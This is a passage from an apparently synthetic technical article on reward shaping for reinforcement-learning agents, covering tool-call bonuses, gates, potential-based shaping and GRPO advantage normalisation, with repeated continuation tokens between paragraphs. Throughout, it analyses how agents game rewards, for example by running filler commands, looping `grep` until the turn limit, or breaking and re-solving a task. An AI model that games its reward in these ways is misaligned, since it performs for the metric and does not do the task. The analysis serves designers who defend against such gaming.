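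$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{200}\right)$$

until step 200, and 0 after that. The format reward stays at 0.1 throughout. Applying the guarantee to the reward at each step gives these limits.

| Training step | Weight of the tool-call reward | Largest loss at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 55 points |
| 50 | 0.85 | 48 points |
| 100 | 0.50 | 30 points |
| 150 | 0.15 | 12 points |
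| 200 onwards | 0 | 5 points |

The remaining 5 points come from the format reward, and little of that loss is likely to occur because correct formatting rarely conflicts with solving the task. The mathematics runs lasted 300 steps, with no tool-call reward in the last 100. The policy needs those steps to drop habits that are no longer rewarded.

SPEAR compared this schedule with two alternatives on a 32-billion-parameter model solving math problems with a code interpreter. Without a tool-call reward, the model's code often failed because of missing imports, undefined variables or bad indentation, and the model soon stopped writing code and reasoned in text. With a constant tool-call reward, it learned to use the interpreter but then made so many calls that it ran out of context before submitting an answer, and its accuracy fell. The scheduled reward avoided both problems. The constant reward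 was also capped at 1, so the cap alone wasn't enough to prevent the drop in accuracy.

The benefit of the scheduled reward varied across tasks and models. The team added it to a version of the method that already replayed the agent's past successes. With two 32B models, it raised scores in all eight comparisons on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, by 0.5 to 5.0 points. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, it raised a 1.5B model's success rate with GRPO from 77.3% to 88.9% but lowered a 7B model's from 90.6% to 85.2%. The team suggests that the task and the algorithm may explain the exceptions. The larger model may also have had less to learn about acting in the game, and so gained less from the extra reward.

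The same paper advises a decay of 100 to 200 steps, longer for tools that are hard to master and close to zero for a model that already uses its tools well. The agent that repairs programs probably needs almost no decay period, since language models can already run shell commands. A decay schedule makes more sense for an unfamiliar tool with complicated arguments.

A schedule may not remove every habit the bonus created. On questions that require searching, SPEAR's 7B and 14B agents averaged about 14 calls, more than the ten that can earn a reward. The team attributes the extra calls to exploration that the reward encouraged early in training, and considers them useful for checking answers. Without call counts for agents trained with no tool-call reward, it's hard to say how many of the calls the early reward caused.

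### SpeechGym's uncapped bonus

The bonus of 0.1 per successful call in *SpeechGym* has no cap. Over 50 steps it could total 5 without discounting. With the discount, its value at the start of the episode is

$$0.1 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{50}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 3.95$$

Completing the task earns 1. An agent that makes ten successful calls and completes the task with the last one has a discounted return of about 0.96 from the calls and 0.91 from the outcome, for a total of 1.87. A real solution would earn less per step because the agent also has to talk to the customer, which earns no bonus. An agent that repeats a harmless lookup for 50 steps without completing the task earns 3.95.

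With the equal penalty for failed calls, the total can range from −3.95 to 3.95. That range is almost eight times the undiscounted outcome reward, and discounting makes a late success worth even less. The guarantee therefore sets no limit here, because no policy can lose more than 100 percentage points of success. To limit the loss to 10 points over 50 steps, ignoring discounting, the designers would have had to set the bonus and penalty at 0.001 per call, a hundredth of the actual amount.

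Yet the trained agent improved on an independent benchmark and showed little sign of padding. Without the guarantee, the reward permits a bad optimum, but training may not reach it. *SpeechGym* trains only a small set of added weights and clips each update, relying on these two limits to keep the agent close to the original model. This may have stopped the agent from discovering or fully exploiting the repeated lookup. The protection would be weaker in a longer run or one that updates all the weights.

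### The path to the optimum

A small budget also doesn't ensure that a particular run will end at a good policy. The guarantee applies only to a policy that maximizes the total return, and training may stop before reaching one. If the final policy's return is $\varepsilon$ below the maximum, the same proof bounds the loss at $B + \varepsilon$. For an agent that never repairs anything, $\varepsilon$ can be nearly as large as the whole outcome reward, however small $B$ is.

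This is more likely because a clean exit is far easier to obtain than a repair. *GDPO* (2026), which studies training with several rewards, reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it whatever weights the designer assigns. Reducing the bonus's weight may therefore fail to make the model prioritize repairs, although the paper doesn't test shell commands.

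*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes an ALFWorld agent whose bonus was very small relative to its outcome reward. The agent predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program checked each prediction. At each step, the bonus was 0.1 times the change in the agent's prediction score since the previous step. When these changes are summed over an episode, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total bonus always lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Success earned a reward of 10. A policy that maximizes the combined reward therefore has a success rate at most 2 percentage points (0.2/10) below the best achievable.

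In the ALFWorld runs that kept this bonus with GRPO's standard normalization, the agent's predictions became almost perfectly accurate while its success rate fell to about zero. These policies were far below the maximum return, since even occasional success would have received much more reward than perfect prediction. When Wang stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation, success returned to the level of a matching run without the bonus, which suggests that rescaling small rewards caused the collapse. The results come from one independent researcher's preprint, and the bonus rewarded predictions, not clean exits. But the collapse recurred across model sizes and group sizes, and limiting the total bonus per episode to 1% of the success reward did not prevent it.

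## Choosing the form: flat bonus, penalty, gate or potential difference

The designer has to change what earns the reward, not just its size, to rank an honest failed attempt above one that only runs `true`.

The table applies six forms of reward to four episodes. The successful repair (6 clean exits in 8 commands) and the honest failed attempt (14 in 20) come from the previous section. We assume here that all ten hidden tests failed at the start, and that the failed attempt also stopped the crash and fixed four of them. The padded episode edits a comment in the program and then runs `true` 29 times.

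| Form of the reward | Successful repair | Honest failed attempt | Comment edit, then `true` | Finishes at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 for each clean exit | 1.06 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0 |
| −0.01 for each failed command | 0.98 | −0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 once, when the script first runs without crashing | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 for each clean exit, if the repair succeeds | 1.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 for each clean exit, if the agent changed the program | 1.06 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0 |
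| 0.1 × share of failing tests fixed | 1.10 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Only the one-time reward and the reward for fixed tests rank the honest failure above both worthless episodes.

### Penalties

If failed commands are penalized and successful ones earn no bonus, the agent gains nothing by adding an extra `true`. But within a single turn, the reward gap between success and failure is the same as with a bonus of that size, so the penalty still discourages useful commands that might fail.

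When every episode in a group fails, this favours doing nothing. The honest attempt in the table returns −0.06 and the agent that finishes at once returns 0, so an update based on these two episodes makes quitting more likely. The outcome reward can't correct this until some episode succeeds, which can't happen in episodes where the agent quits immediately.

A penalty is safer if the agent can avoid the fault without giving up anything useful. A malformed tool call never helps, and the agent can make the same call with correct syntax. Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025), in *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, deducted 0.5 for each badly formed editing command when they trained small models to repair Python functions. The penalty in *Lean4AgenticRL* likewise targets filler, which the agent can leave out. Penalizing failed shell commands is less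 safe, because the agent often can't know whether a test will fail without running it.

### One-time milestones

An agent can earn a milestone reward only once per episode, so it gains nothing by repeating the action. Wang and colleagues caution in their study of grid-world puzzles that such a bonus can still change which episodes training reinforces. In the repair task, an agent could stop the crash by emptying the file or by adding code that catches and ignores every error, and either trick would earn the same 0.1 as an honest attempt.

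A milestone stops affecting GRPO once every episode in a group reaches it, because each return rises by the same 0.1 and subtracting the group's mean removes it. This is convenient late in training, but it also means a milestone can be used to rank failed attempts only if some reach it and others don't.

Running without a crash may be too easy a milestone for many repair tasks. In the benchmark that Rainone and colleagues built, 81.2% of the broken functions ran but gave wrong answers on the unit tests, so they would have reached the milestone before the agent made any edit. Only 2.6% had syntax errors.

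### Bonuses paid only on success

A designer can also give the bonus only when the repair succeeds, so that filler earns nothing in a failed episode. But when every attempt in a group fails, every return is 0, as it was without the bonus. This form therefore gives up the main benefit the designer wanted from a per-turn reward, which was to rank the attempts in those groups.

It can still rank successes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, used it to favour well-organised solutions to mathematics and science problems. They trained a model to score the quality of the reasoning, using pairs of solutions that both reached the right answer. The policy's reward was

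$$r = r_v\,(1 - \alpha + \alpha q)$$

where $r_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, $q$ is the quality score on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. A correct answer therefore earns between 0.8 and 1. Compared with training on correctness alone, this raised average scores by 2.0 to 3.9 points across three models and two sets of benchmarks.

Those gains depended on a score that distinguishes better solutions from worse ones. The number of clean exits doesn't do that, because an agent can add filler after the repair, as happened with the DeepEyes reward. When every episode in a group succeeds, the outcome reward no longer separates them and the bonus alone determines the update, so an agent that has mastered the task would mainly learn to pad.

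A success-only bonus does have a tighter limit on the success it can cost. Let $p^*$ be the highest achievable success rate, $\hat{p}$ the success rate of the policy with the highest total return, and $B$ the maximum bonus. The most successful policy returns at least $p^*$, and the policy that maximises the total returns at most $\hat{p}(1 + B)$, so

$$\hat{p} \ge \frac{p^*}{1 + B}$$

With $B$ = 0.1 and a best success rate of 50%, the loss in success rate is at most 4.5 percentage points. If failed episodes can earn the bonus too, the limit is 10 points.

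### Gated Reward Accumulation

A *gate* withholds minor rewards until a more important reward reaches a threshold. If the threshold is below full success, some failed episodes can pass it, so the gated reward can still score some failures higher than others. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on software repair in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate episodes from a larger model, then trained it with GRPO for up to 100 steps. The agent had 15 turns to work with a shell, an editor and web search, and ended an episode by calling a submit tool.

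The outcome reward had four levels:

- −2 if the agent never submitted
- −1 if it submitted without changing the code
- 0 if its change failed the tests
- 10 if its change passed

Each turn can earn 0.1 for correct format, 0.1 for a call that executed, and up to 0.2 for the choice of tool. Gated Reward Accumulation grants these per-turn rewards only if the agent submits an actual change.

Another version, trained for comparison, added all the rewards together. Each successful shell command earned 0.4, so an agent that ran 15 of them, reached the turn limit and never submitted would return 4.0, which is 6.0 minus the penalty of 2 for failing to submit. An agent that submitted a failing change on turn 5 would return only 2.0. The trained agent learned to run `grep` repeatedly until it ran out of turns. Its total reward rose throughout training while its outcome reward fell.

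These are the results on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Submitted | Submitted a change | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| All rewards added, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gated rewards, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gated rewards, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

The gate prevented the collapse, but the agent didn't get better at repairing software. It solved about one issue in 500 both before and after training. Submissions rose, but at step 75 about 71% of episodes ended with the agent submitting unchanged code, up from 28% before training. Those episodes received no per-turn reward because they didn't pass the gate, so the agent probably learned to submit from the outcome reward, which was −1 for an empty submission and −2 for none.

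Sun and colleagues also varied the threshold. With no gate, submissions and changes fell to zero after about 75 steps. When the agent had to solve the task to pass the gate, both rates still improved, but more slowly than when it only had to submit. This suggests the per-turn rewards helped somewhat, although the comparison covers submissions and changes rather than solved tasks.

Anyone copying the method should check how the code handles a failing change, because the paper's description and formula conflict. In the description, such a change passes the gate. But the formula withholds the per-turn rewards when the outcome reward is at or below the threshold of 0, and a failing change scores exactly 0. Implemented literally, the formula would turn the gate into a success-only bonus.

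A gate also needs a condition that filler can't easily satisfy. In the opening table, editing a comment counts as changing the program, and the padded episode then earns more than the honest attempt. Requiring the agent to make a failing test pass would stop this, but the agent could still pad the episode after the test passes.

### Potential differences

All these forms can change which policy is best. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives the condition a per-step reward must meet to avoid this. At every point in an episode, any action that maximises the total per-step reward from then on must also maximise the expected final outcome. Because the condition concerns totals, a useless command can earn a reward as long as the agent later loses the same amount.

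*Potential-based shaping* does this systematically. The designer assigns each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, an estimate of how promising it is. As Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, give the formula, the shaping term for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 if the trainer doesn't discount later rewards. The agent gains when the potential rises and loses when it falls. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding this term doesn't change which policies are optimal.

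To see why, consider an episode of $T$ turns, with $s_1$ the state before the first turn and $s_{T+1}$ the state at the end. The discounted sum of the shaping terms is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

Each potential in the middle appears twice, once added and once subtracted with the same discount, so it cancels. If the final potential is 0, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains. The policy hasn't acted yet in the first state, which contains just the prompt and the untouched container. Every policy's expected return on that task therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change.

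Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, prove this for undiscounted episodes and add that a bonus for particular actions can change the best policy. They trained a controller to decide when an agent should check, revise or submit its work. They rewarded the controller only for the final task score, because a reward for checking or revising might encourage unnecessary steps.

### Exit codes as a potential

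For the repair task, let the potential be 1 if the last command exited cleanly and 0 otherwise, except that it is always 0 at the start and end of an episode. A short episode without discounting might go like this.

| Turn | Action | Exit status | Potential before | Potential after | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the script, which crashes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Reads `sales.py` | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
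| 3 | Runs `true` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Finishes | none | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The agent gains 1 in turn 2 and loses it when it finishes. Running `true` earns nothing, and 20 more such commands wouldn't either. If the agent had run the crashing script again in turn 3, it would have lost the 1 then instead of at the end. Over the whole episode, neither filler commands nor reproducing the crash changes the total reward.

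This works only if the potential is 0 at the end, a condition that Müller and Kudenko attribute to Grześ (2017). If the designer left it at 1 after a clean final command, the agent would lose nothing in turn 4 and the terms would total 1. The agent could then earn as much by running `true` before finishing as by repairing the program. The code must also set the potential to 0 when the agent runs out of turns, or the agent could keep the reward by never finishing.

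The discount in the shaping term must match the one the trainer uses to add up rewards. Suppose the term uses 0.99 but the trainer takes a plain sum. Each clean state before the end then lowers the agent's total reward by 0.01. An agent that runs `true` 29 times and finishes loses 0.29, while one whose 29 commands all fail loses nothing, so a shaping term that would be harmless with matching discounts ends up favoring errors.

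### Why GRPO gets nothing from it

Potential differences have no effect in ordinary GRPO because of the same cancellation that makes them safe. Without discounting, the shaping terms add the same constant to the return of every episode of a task. GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group's mean, and the constant doesn't change the standard deviation. The advantages are therefore the same as with the outcome reward alone, and a group in which every episode fails still gives no update.

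Crediting each turn separately doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the trainer credits each turn with all the rewards from that turn onwards, as *SpeechGym* does. From turn $t$, the shaping terms sum to $-\Phi(s_t)$, which depends only on the state before the agent acts, so the sum is the same whether the agent then runs a useful test or `true`. The terms may make individual updates noisier or steadier, but on average they don't favour one action over another.

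Potential-difference terms can guide learning only when a turn's credit depends more on its own reward than on the rewards that follow. This can happen early in PPO training, when the network that estimates future reward hasn't learned that later terms will cancel this turn's reward, so a clean exit after an error gets too much credit. The effect fades as the estimates improve. The potential can therefore influence early exploration without changing which policy is optimal.

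Under MT-GRPO's turn-by-turn comparison, a clean exit that follows an error would keep its credit, because the later loss counts against a different turn. The proof for potential differences depends on adding the gain and the loss together, so it doesn't cover this use. The exit-code potential would again encourage clean exits for their own sake.

Müller and Kudenko apply potential-based shaping to simulated robot tasks, which suit it better because the agent learns from individual steps. A small vision-language model judges which of two images is closer to the goal, and the system learns a potential from these judgements. Because the proof holds for any potential, they expect wrong judgements to slow learning but not to change the goal. They cap the potential at 0.9, below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so the last step still earns a positive reward. With the exit-code potential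 above, a successful finish after a clean command would receive 1 − 1 = 0 on that turn, giving a learner that focuses on immediate rewards little reason to finish.

### A doubtful claim of invariance

Zhang and colleagues' success-only bonus seems not to preserve the optimal policies, although they claim it does because it is a form of potential-based shaping. In their derivation, the potential of a partial solution is its quality score if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. When they add up the shaping terms, the quality score of the finished solution remains, so the final potential is not zero, and the proof doesn't treat the end of the episode separately. The potential also depends on whether the final answer will be correct, which the partial solution doesn't determine.

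A small example shows the consequence. Suppose one method answers 90% of questions correctly with a quality score of 0.2, and another answers 85% correctly with a score of 0.9. Their average rewards are

$$0.90 \times (0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2) = 0.756 \qquad 0.85 \times (0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9) = 0.833$$

Training on this reward favours the less accurate method. Even between two methods that are always correct, it favours the one with better reasoning, whereas the original reward gives them equal scores. The bonus is meant to create that preference, so it must change the set of optimal policies. If the terms had summed to a constant, GRPO would have cancelled them and the bonus couldn't have affected training.

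The improvement in test scores doesn't depend on the theorem. A correct answer always earns at least 0.8 of the maximum reward, so the policy that maximises this reward must still succeed at least 80% as often as the most accurate policy. A designer should rely on this weaker guarantee instead of the claimed invariance.

### Rewarding progress

A designer who trains with GRPO can leave out the final deduction that returns the potential to zero. The total shaping reward is then the final potential minus the initial one, which changes the objective. The potential should therefore measure something the designer wants in the finished program, such as the share of hidden tests that pass. The agent can't gain reward by repeatedly breaking and fixing a test, because each break subtracts as much as the next fix adds.

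When GRPO uses whole-episode returns, the trainer only needs to run the tests at the start and end, because the potentials in between cancel. This gives the partial credit described earlier, which also needs strong tests. A potential that measures something other than test results is still risky, as *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* showed with its prediction bonus.

Rainone and colleagues compared several rewards for progress. Their agents edit a broken Python function one command at a time, with up to 10 turns, and the system runs the unit tests after each edit. They tried three task rewards:

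- 1 on a turn that solves the task, if the previous turn hadn't already solved it
- the change in the share of tests that pass
- the change in that share, plus a small bonus for making the code look more like a reference solution

The first gave the best results, and using only the change in the share of tests gave the worst. The researchers report only this ranking, not the scores, so the size of the difference is unknown.

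They don't explain the ranking, but one of their examples suggests a reason. The task is to check whether a triangle is scalene, and the correct answers to its three tests are true, false and true. A function that always returns true passes two of the tests, so it earns two thirds of the available progress reward but nothing under the reward for solving the task. Partial credit may work better with a larger and more varied set of tests.

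The reward for the solving turn is essentially the outcome reward, given when the agent solves the task instead of at the end of the episode. It can't rank episodes that all fail, but it can improve how credit is assigned to turns within a successful one. Rainone and colleagues credit each turn with the rewards from that turn onwards and compare this total with the total for the same turn in other episodes. Each turn up to and including the solving turn is credited with the reward of 1, and later turns get none of it. To do this in the running example, the trainer would have to run the hidden tests after every turn and hide the results from the agent.

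After the full training method, which also included imitating artificial repair examples, the 1-billion-parameter model solved 7.8% of a separate set of repair tasks, up from 1.3% when it answered directly. The 3-billion-parameter model rose from 6.9% to 13.8%, but the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 33.4% to 21.7%. Both the training and the method of answering differ in these comparisons, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward.

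The reward as described also has a loophole. An agent could solve the task, break the program and solve it again, earning 1 for each solution. It would lose 0.5 each time it didn't exit after a solution, but each repetition would still gain it 0.5. An agent that solved the task on turns 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and then exited would earn 3 instead of 1. The paper doesn't report this behaviour. A designer can close the loophole by rewarding only the first solution in each episode, or by deducting 1 whenever the agent breaks a working program.

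## Checking what advantage normalisation does to a small bonus

A budget limits how much reward an agent can collect in bonuses but not how strongly those bonuses change the policy, because GRPO divides each group's differences in return by their standard deviation. When every episode in a group fails, this division can turn a tiny bonus into a full-sized advantage.

### Why a bonus a hundred times smaller has the same effect

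In *SpeechGym*'s example, four failed episodes have returns of 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, entirely from bonuses and penalties for tool calls.

- The mean is 0.125, so the differences from it are +0.175, −0.225, +0.075 and −0.025.
- The variance is (0.175² + 0.225² + 0.075² + 0.025²) / 4 = 0.0219, and the standard deviation is 0.148.
- The advantages are +1.18, −1.52, +0.51 and −0.17.

If the designer divides every bonus and penalty by 100, the differences and the standard deviation both shrink by a factor of 100, and the advantages stay the same. For any positive factor $c$,

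$$\frac{cG_i - \text{mean}(cG_1, \dots, cG_N)}{\text{std}(cG_1, \dots, cG_N)} = \frac{G_i - \text{mean}(G_1, \dots, G_N)}{\text{std}(G_1, \dots, G_N)}$$

Only the small constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator breaks this equality. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the advantages in the example change by less than 0.1%.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured how much the division magnifies ordinary outcome rewards. In groups of eight with mixed results, the average factor was 2.84 on hard prompts and 2.43 on easy ones. In the example above, the factor is 6.8 for the original bonuses and 676 for the smaller ones. This magnification is probably how the prediction bonus in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* came to dominate training, although it was worth at most 1% of the reward for success.

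### When one episode succeeds

Suppose instead that one of four episodes repairs the program, so the outcomes are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the bonuses are 0.05, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.08. The returns are 1.05, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.427. The advantages are +1.73, −0.50, −0.69 and −0.54.

Without the bonus, each failure would have had an advantage of −0.58. The bonus separates the failures slightly, but all three still become less probable. Here a smaller bonus does have a smaller effect. Dividing the bonus by 100 gives the three failures advantages of −0.577, −0.578 and −0.577.

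The bonus therefore influences the policy mainly on tasks the agent can't yet solve, where the size of the bonus hardly matters. It also becomes the main influence when every episode in a group succeeds, but an agent that rarely succeeds will produce few such groups.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact result that shows how much the bonus changes. If rewards are 1 or 0 and $k$ of $G$ episodes succeed, the GRPO update for the group is

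$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average change to the weights that would make the successful episodes more probable, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same average for the failed ones. The factor $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, which is largest when half the episodes succeed and zero when they all fail. With a bonus, an all-fail group still contributes to the update if its episodes earn different bonuses, and normalisation gives even a small difference full weight.

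The same algebra gives an average absolute advantage of $2\sigma$ in a group with 0-or-1 rewards, which is 0.66 for one success in 8 episodes and 0.35 for one in 32. If the bonuses in an all-fail group are roughly normally distributed, the average is about 0.8. A group whose episodes differ only in clean exits can therefore have a larger total absolute advantage than a group with a rare success.

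If an agent succeeds 2% of the time and trains in groups of 8, every attempt fails in about 85% of groups. With a clean-exit bonus of any size, those groups would supply about 87% of the total absolute advantage.

### Leaving out the division

The most direct remedy is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this in a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO, which also stops dividing each episode's loss by its length. The four failed episodes then have advantages of +0.175, −0.225, +0.075 and −0.025, and dividing the bonuses by 100 also divides these advantages by 100. In the mixed group, the successful episode has an advantage of +0.74 and the failures have advantages between −0.21 and −0.29.

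Liu and colleagues had a different reason for the change. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. In a group split 7 to 1, the single answer has an advantage of 2.65 in size and the other seven have 0.38, compared with 1 for every answer in an even split. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, uses the 7 to 1 split as an illustration and describes its advantages as larger than those in an even split, which is true only of the single answer.

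The extra weight can help an agent that rarely succeeds. With the division, one success in 8 gives an update factor of 0.33, which is 66% of the factor for an even split. Bay and Yearick show that without the division the factor is $\sigma^2$, or 0.11, which is 44% of the even-split value. In their simulated training run, GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Leaving out the division therefore shrinks the bonus but also weakens the updates from the rare repairs that the agent most needs to learn from.

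Removing the division has had mixed results in experiments on language models. *GDPO* reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, ordinary GRPO raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 4.7% to 76.3%. Without the division, the share was 0%, although accuracy on the tool calls was nearly the same (29.3% against 30.2%). The correctness reward had a range six times as wide as the format reward's, so the format reward may have been too small to have any effect without the division. In contrast, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the division improved an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 0.06 on average.

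### How Adam can restore the lost size

Smaller advantages give smaller gradients, but trainers commonly pass these through an optimiser that rescales them again. For each weight, the method in *Adam* (2014) takes the step

$$\Delta = \alpha \cdot \frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\hat{m}$ is a running average of the gradient and $\hat{v}$ is a running average of its square. Multiplying every gradient by $c$ multiplies the top by $c$ and the bottom by $\sqrt{c^2} = c$, so the step doesn't change.

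If rewards differ only in their bonuses for batch after batch, Adam can therefore move the weights at nearly full speed, even without dividing by the standard deviation. The risk is greatest at the start of training on tasks the agent never solves, because no earlier, larger gradients are there to reduce Adam's step size.

A batch that also contains successes is safer. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) explains that Adam rescales the batch's gradient as a whole without changing the relative weights of its parts. If one group includes a repair and the others differ only by tiny bonuses, the repair still dominates the step.

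Steps are also small at first when bonus-only batches follow a period of successes, because the running average of squared gradients still includes the earlier, larger ones. *CreditFilter* (2026) derives the step size after the gradient changes scale mid-run, assuming its direction stays constant. The paper states the result for an increase, but the same algebra works for a decrease. Suppose the gradient falls to a hundredth of its size after 100 updates, and the running averages of the gradient and its square keep 90% and 99.9% of their previous values at each update. The steps are then 2% of their former size after 50 more updates, 4% after 1,000 and 37% after 5,000. If the average of squares keeps only 95%, the steps are back to 86% after 200 updates.

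Real gradients are noisy, so these figures are only a guide. *CreditFilter* also notes that the cancellation fails if the trainer clips large gradients or if the small constant in Adam's denominator isn't negligible. A designer who leaves out the division should still check whether training will begin with a long stretch of batches with no successes.

### Normalising over the batch, or setting a floor

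Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually normalises advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group. The trainer can subtract each group's mean and then divide all the results by one standard deviation for the whole batch. In a batch of the two example groups, that standard deviation is 0.319, and the four failed episodes get advantages of +0.55, −0.70, +0.23 and −0.08. With bonuses a hundredth of the size, all four advantages are within 0.01 of zero.

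This protection disappears in a batch with no successes, because the standard deviation then comes entirely from the bonuses. At a 2% success rate, about 8% of batches with 16 groups of 8 contain no successes. Modecrua and colleagues trained with 8 groups of 4. About half of such batches would contain no successes at the same rate, though their own agents succeeded far more often.

A floor on the standard deviation works in every batch. The trainer divides by the group's standard deviation or by a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. A natural minimum is the standard deviation produced by one success and no bonuses, which is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, or 0.433 for groups of 4 and 0.331 for groups of 8. Groups whose outcomes differ then keep almost exactly their usual GRPO advantages. The four failed episodes get +0.40, −0.52, +0.17 and −0.06, and these advantages would be 100 times smaller if the bonuses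 were.

The usual $\epsilon$ is too small to act as such a floor. A floor would also weaken small but real differences in outcome if the verifier gives partial credit, and Adam can still rescale the gradients from a long run of bonus-only batches. This floor follows from the arithmetic but has not been tested, so it needs its own trial run.

### Dropping groups with identical outcomes

Discarding groups with identical outcomes is one of the simpler fixes for a shortage of signal, and it also works here. In the examples, it removes the four failed episodes and keeps the mixed group. *DAPO* (2025) filters on correctness rather than total reward. A trainer that filters on total reward would keep nearly every all-fail group, because the bonuses make the returns differ. The designer should therefore check which quantity the code uses.

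Filtering on correctness removes the danger from all-fail groups, but it also removes the reason for having the bonus. The bonus's only remaining effect is to slightly rank the failures in mixed groups. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang et al.) made nearly the opposite choice and used process rewards only in groups with a pass rate of 0% or at least 75%.

The filter leaves out of training the hardest tasks and any the agent has already mastered. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) draws more samples for the hard ones instead.

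*DAPO* reports that training with its filter reached the same performance in less time. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that the filter held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at about step 75. It suggests that filtering may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave the inferior ones. But *DAPO* discards whole groups of responses, so either the implementation was different or the explanation is wrong.

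### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* applies GRPO's formula to each reward on its own, multiplies each result by a weight, and adds them. For an outcome reward and a bonus with weight $w$, this gives

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + w\,A_i^{\text{bonus}}$$

With $w$ = 0.1, the sums for the four failed episodes are +0.12, −0.15, +0.05 and −0.02 before a final step rescales them over the whole batch. The number of reward points per clean exit no longer matters in any group, and $w$ alone sets the bonus's strength. This makes the bonus easier to reason about than one whose effect depends on how the rest of the group did.

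The weight $w$ on the normalised bonus has to be small. In the mixed group, the bonuses alone normalise to −0.41, +1.24, −1.40 and +0.58. With $w$ = 0.1, the three failures end with advantages of −0.45, −0.72 and −0.52. With $w$ = 1, the failure with the highest bonus ends with an advantage of +0.66, so training makes that failed repair more likely because it collected a bonus of 0.10 instead of 0.02.

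Separate normalisation can also enlarge a rare or trivial difference. Suppose seven of eight episodes have 12 clean exits and the eighth has 13 because the agent ran an extra `ls`. The eighth gets a bonus advantage of +2.65 and the others each get −0.38. The outcome part would produce the same advantages if only one of the eight episodes had a successful repair.

The final rescaling can also cancel the weight. If a batch contains only all-fail groups, every sum is $w$ times a normalised bonus. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation removes $w$ and returns the four failed episodes to +1.18, −1.52, +0.51 and −0.17. According to the paper, omitting this rescaling occasionally caused training to fail, so a designer can't simply delete it.

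In its tool-calling experiments, *GDPO* had higher average accuracy than ordinary GRPO, at 32.8% against 30.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40.9% against 39.2% for a 3-billion one. In another experiment, closer to a clean-exit bonus, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, rewarding it for passing tests and staying within a length limit. They then added a reward of 1 for code that ran without compilation or runtime errors.

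| Test set | Tests passed, without → with the new reward | Programs with errors, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Apps | 68.3% → 67.8% | 23.5% → 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 65.8% → 65.6% | 13.2% → 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 71.2% → 69.4% | 5.6% → 1.8% |
| Taco | 48.4% → 45.1% | 36.2% → 28.0% |

The code crashed less often but passed slightly fewer tests on all four sets. Under ordinary GRPO, the same addition raised the pass rate on three of the four. Separate normalisation may have given the easy reward more influence, although the differences are small and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between runs.

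The paper warns that an easy reward can dominate regardless of its weight, based on tests with a length reward. Cutting that reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers to AIME problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

### Comparing turns instead of whole episodes

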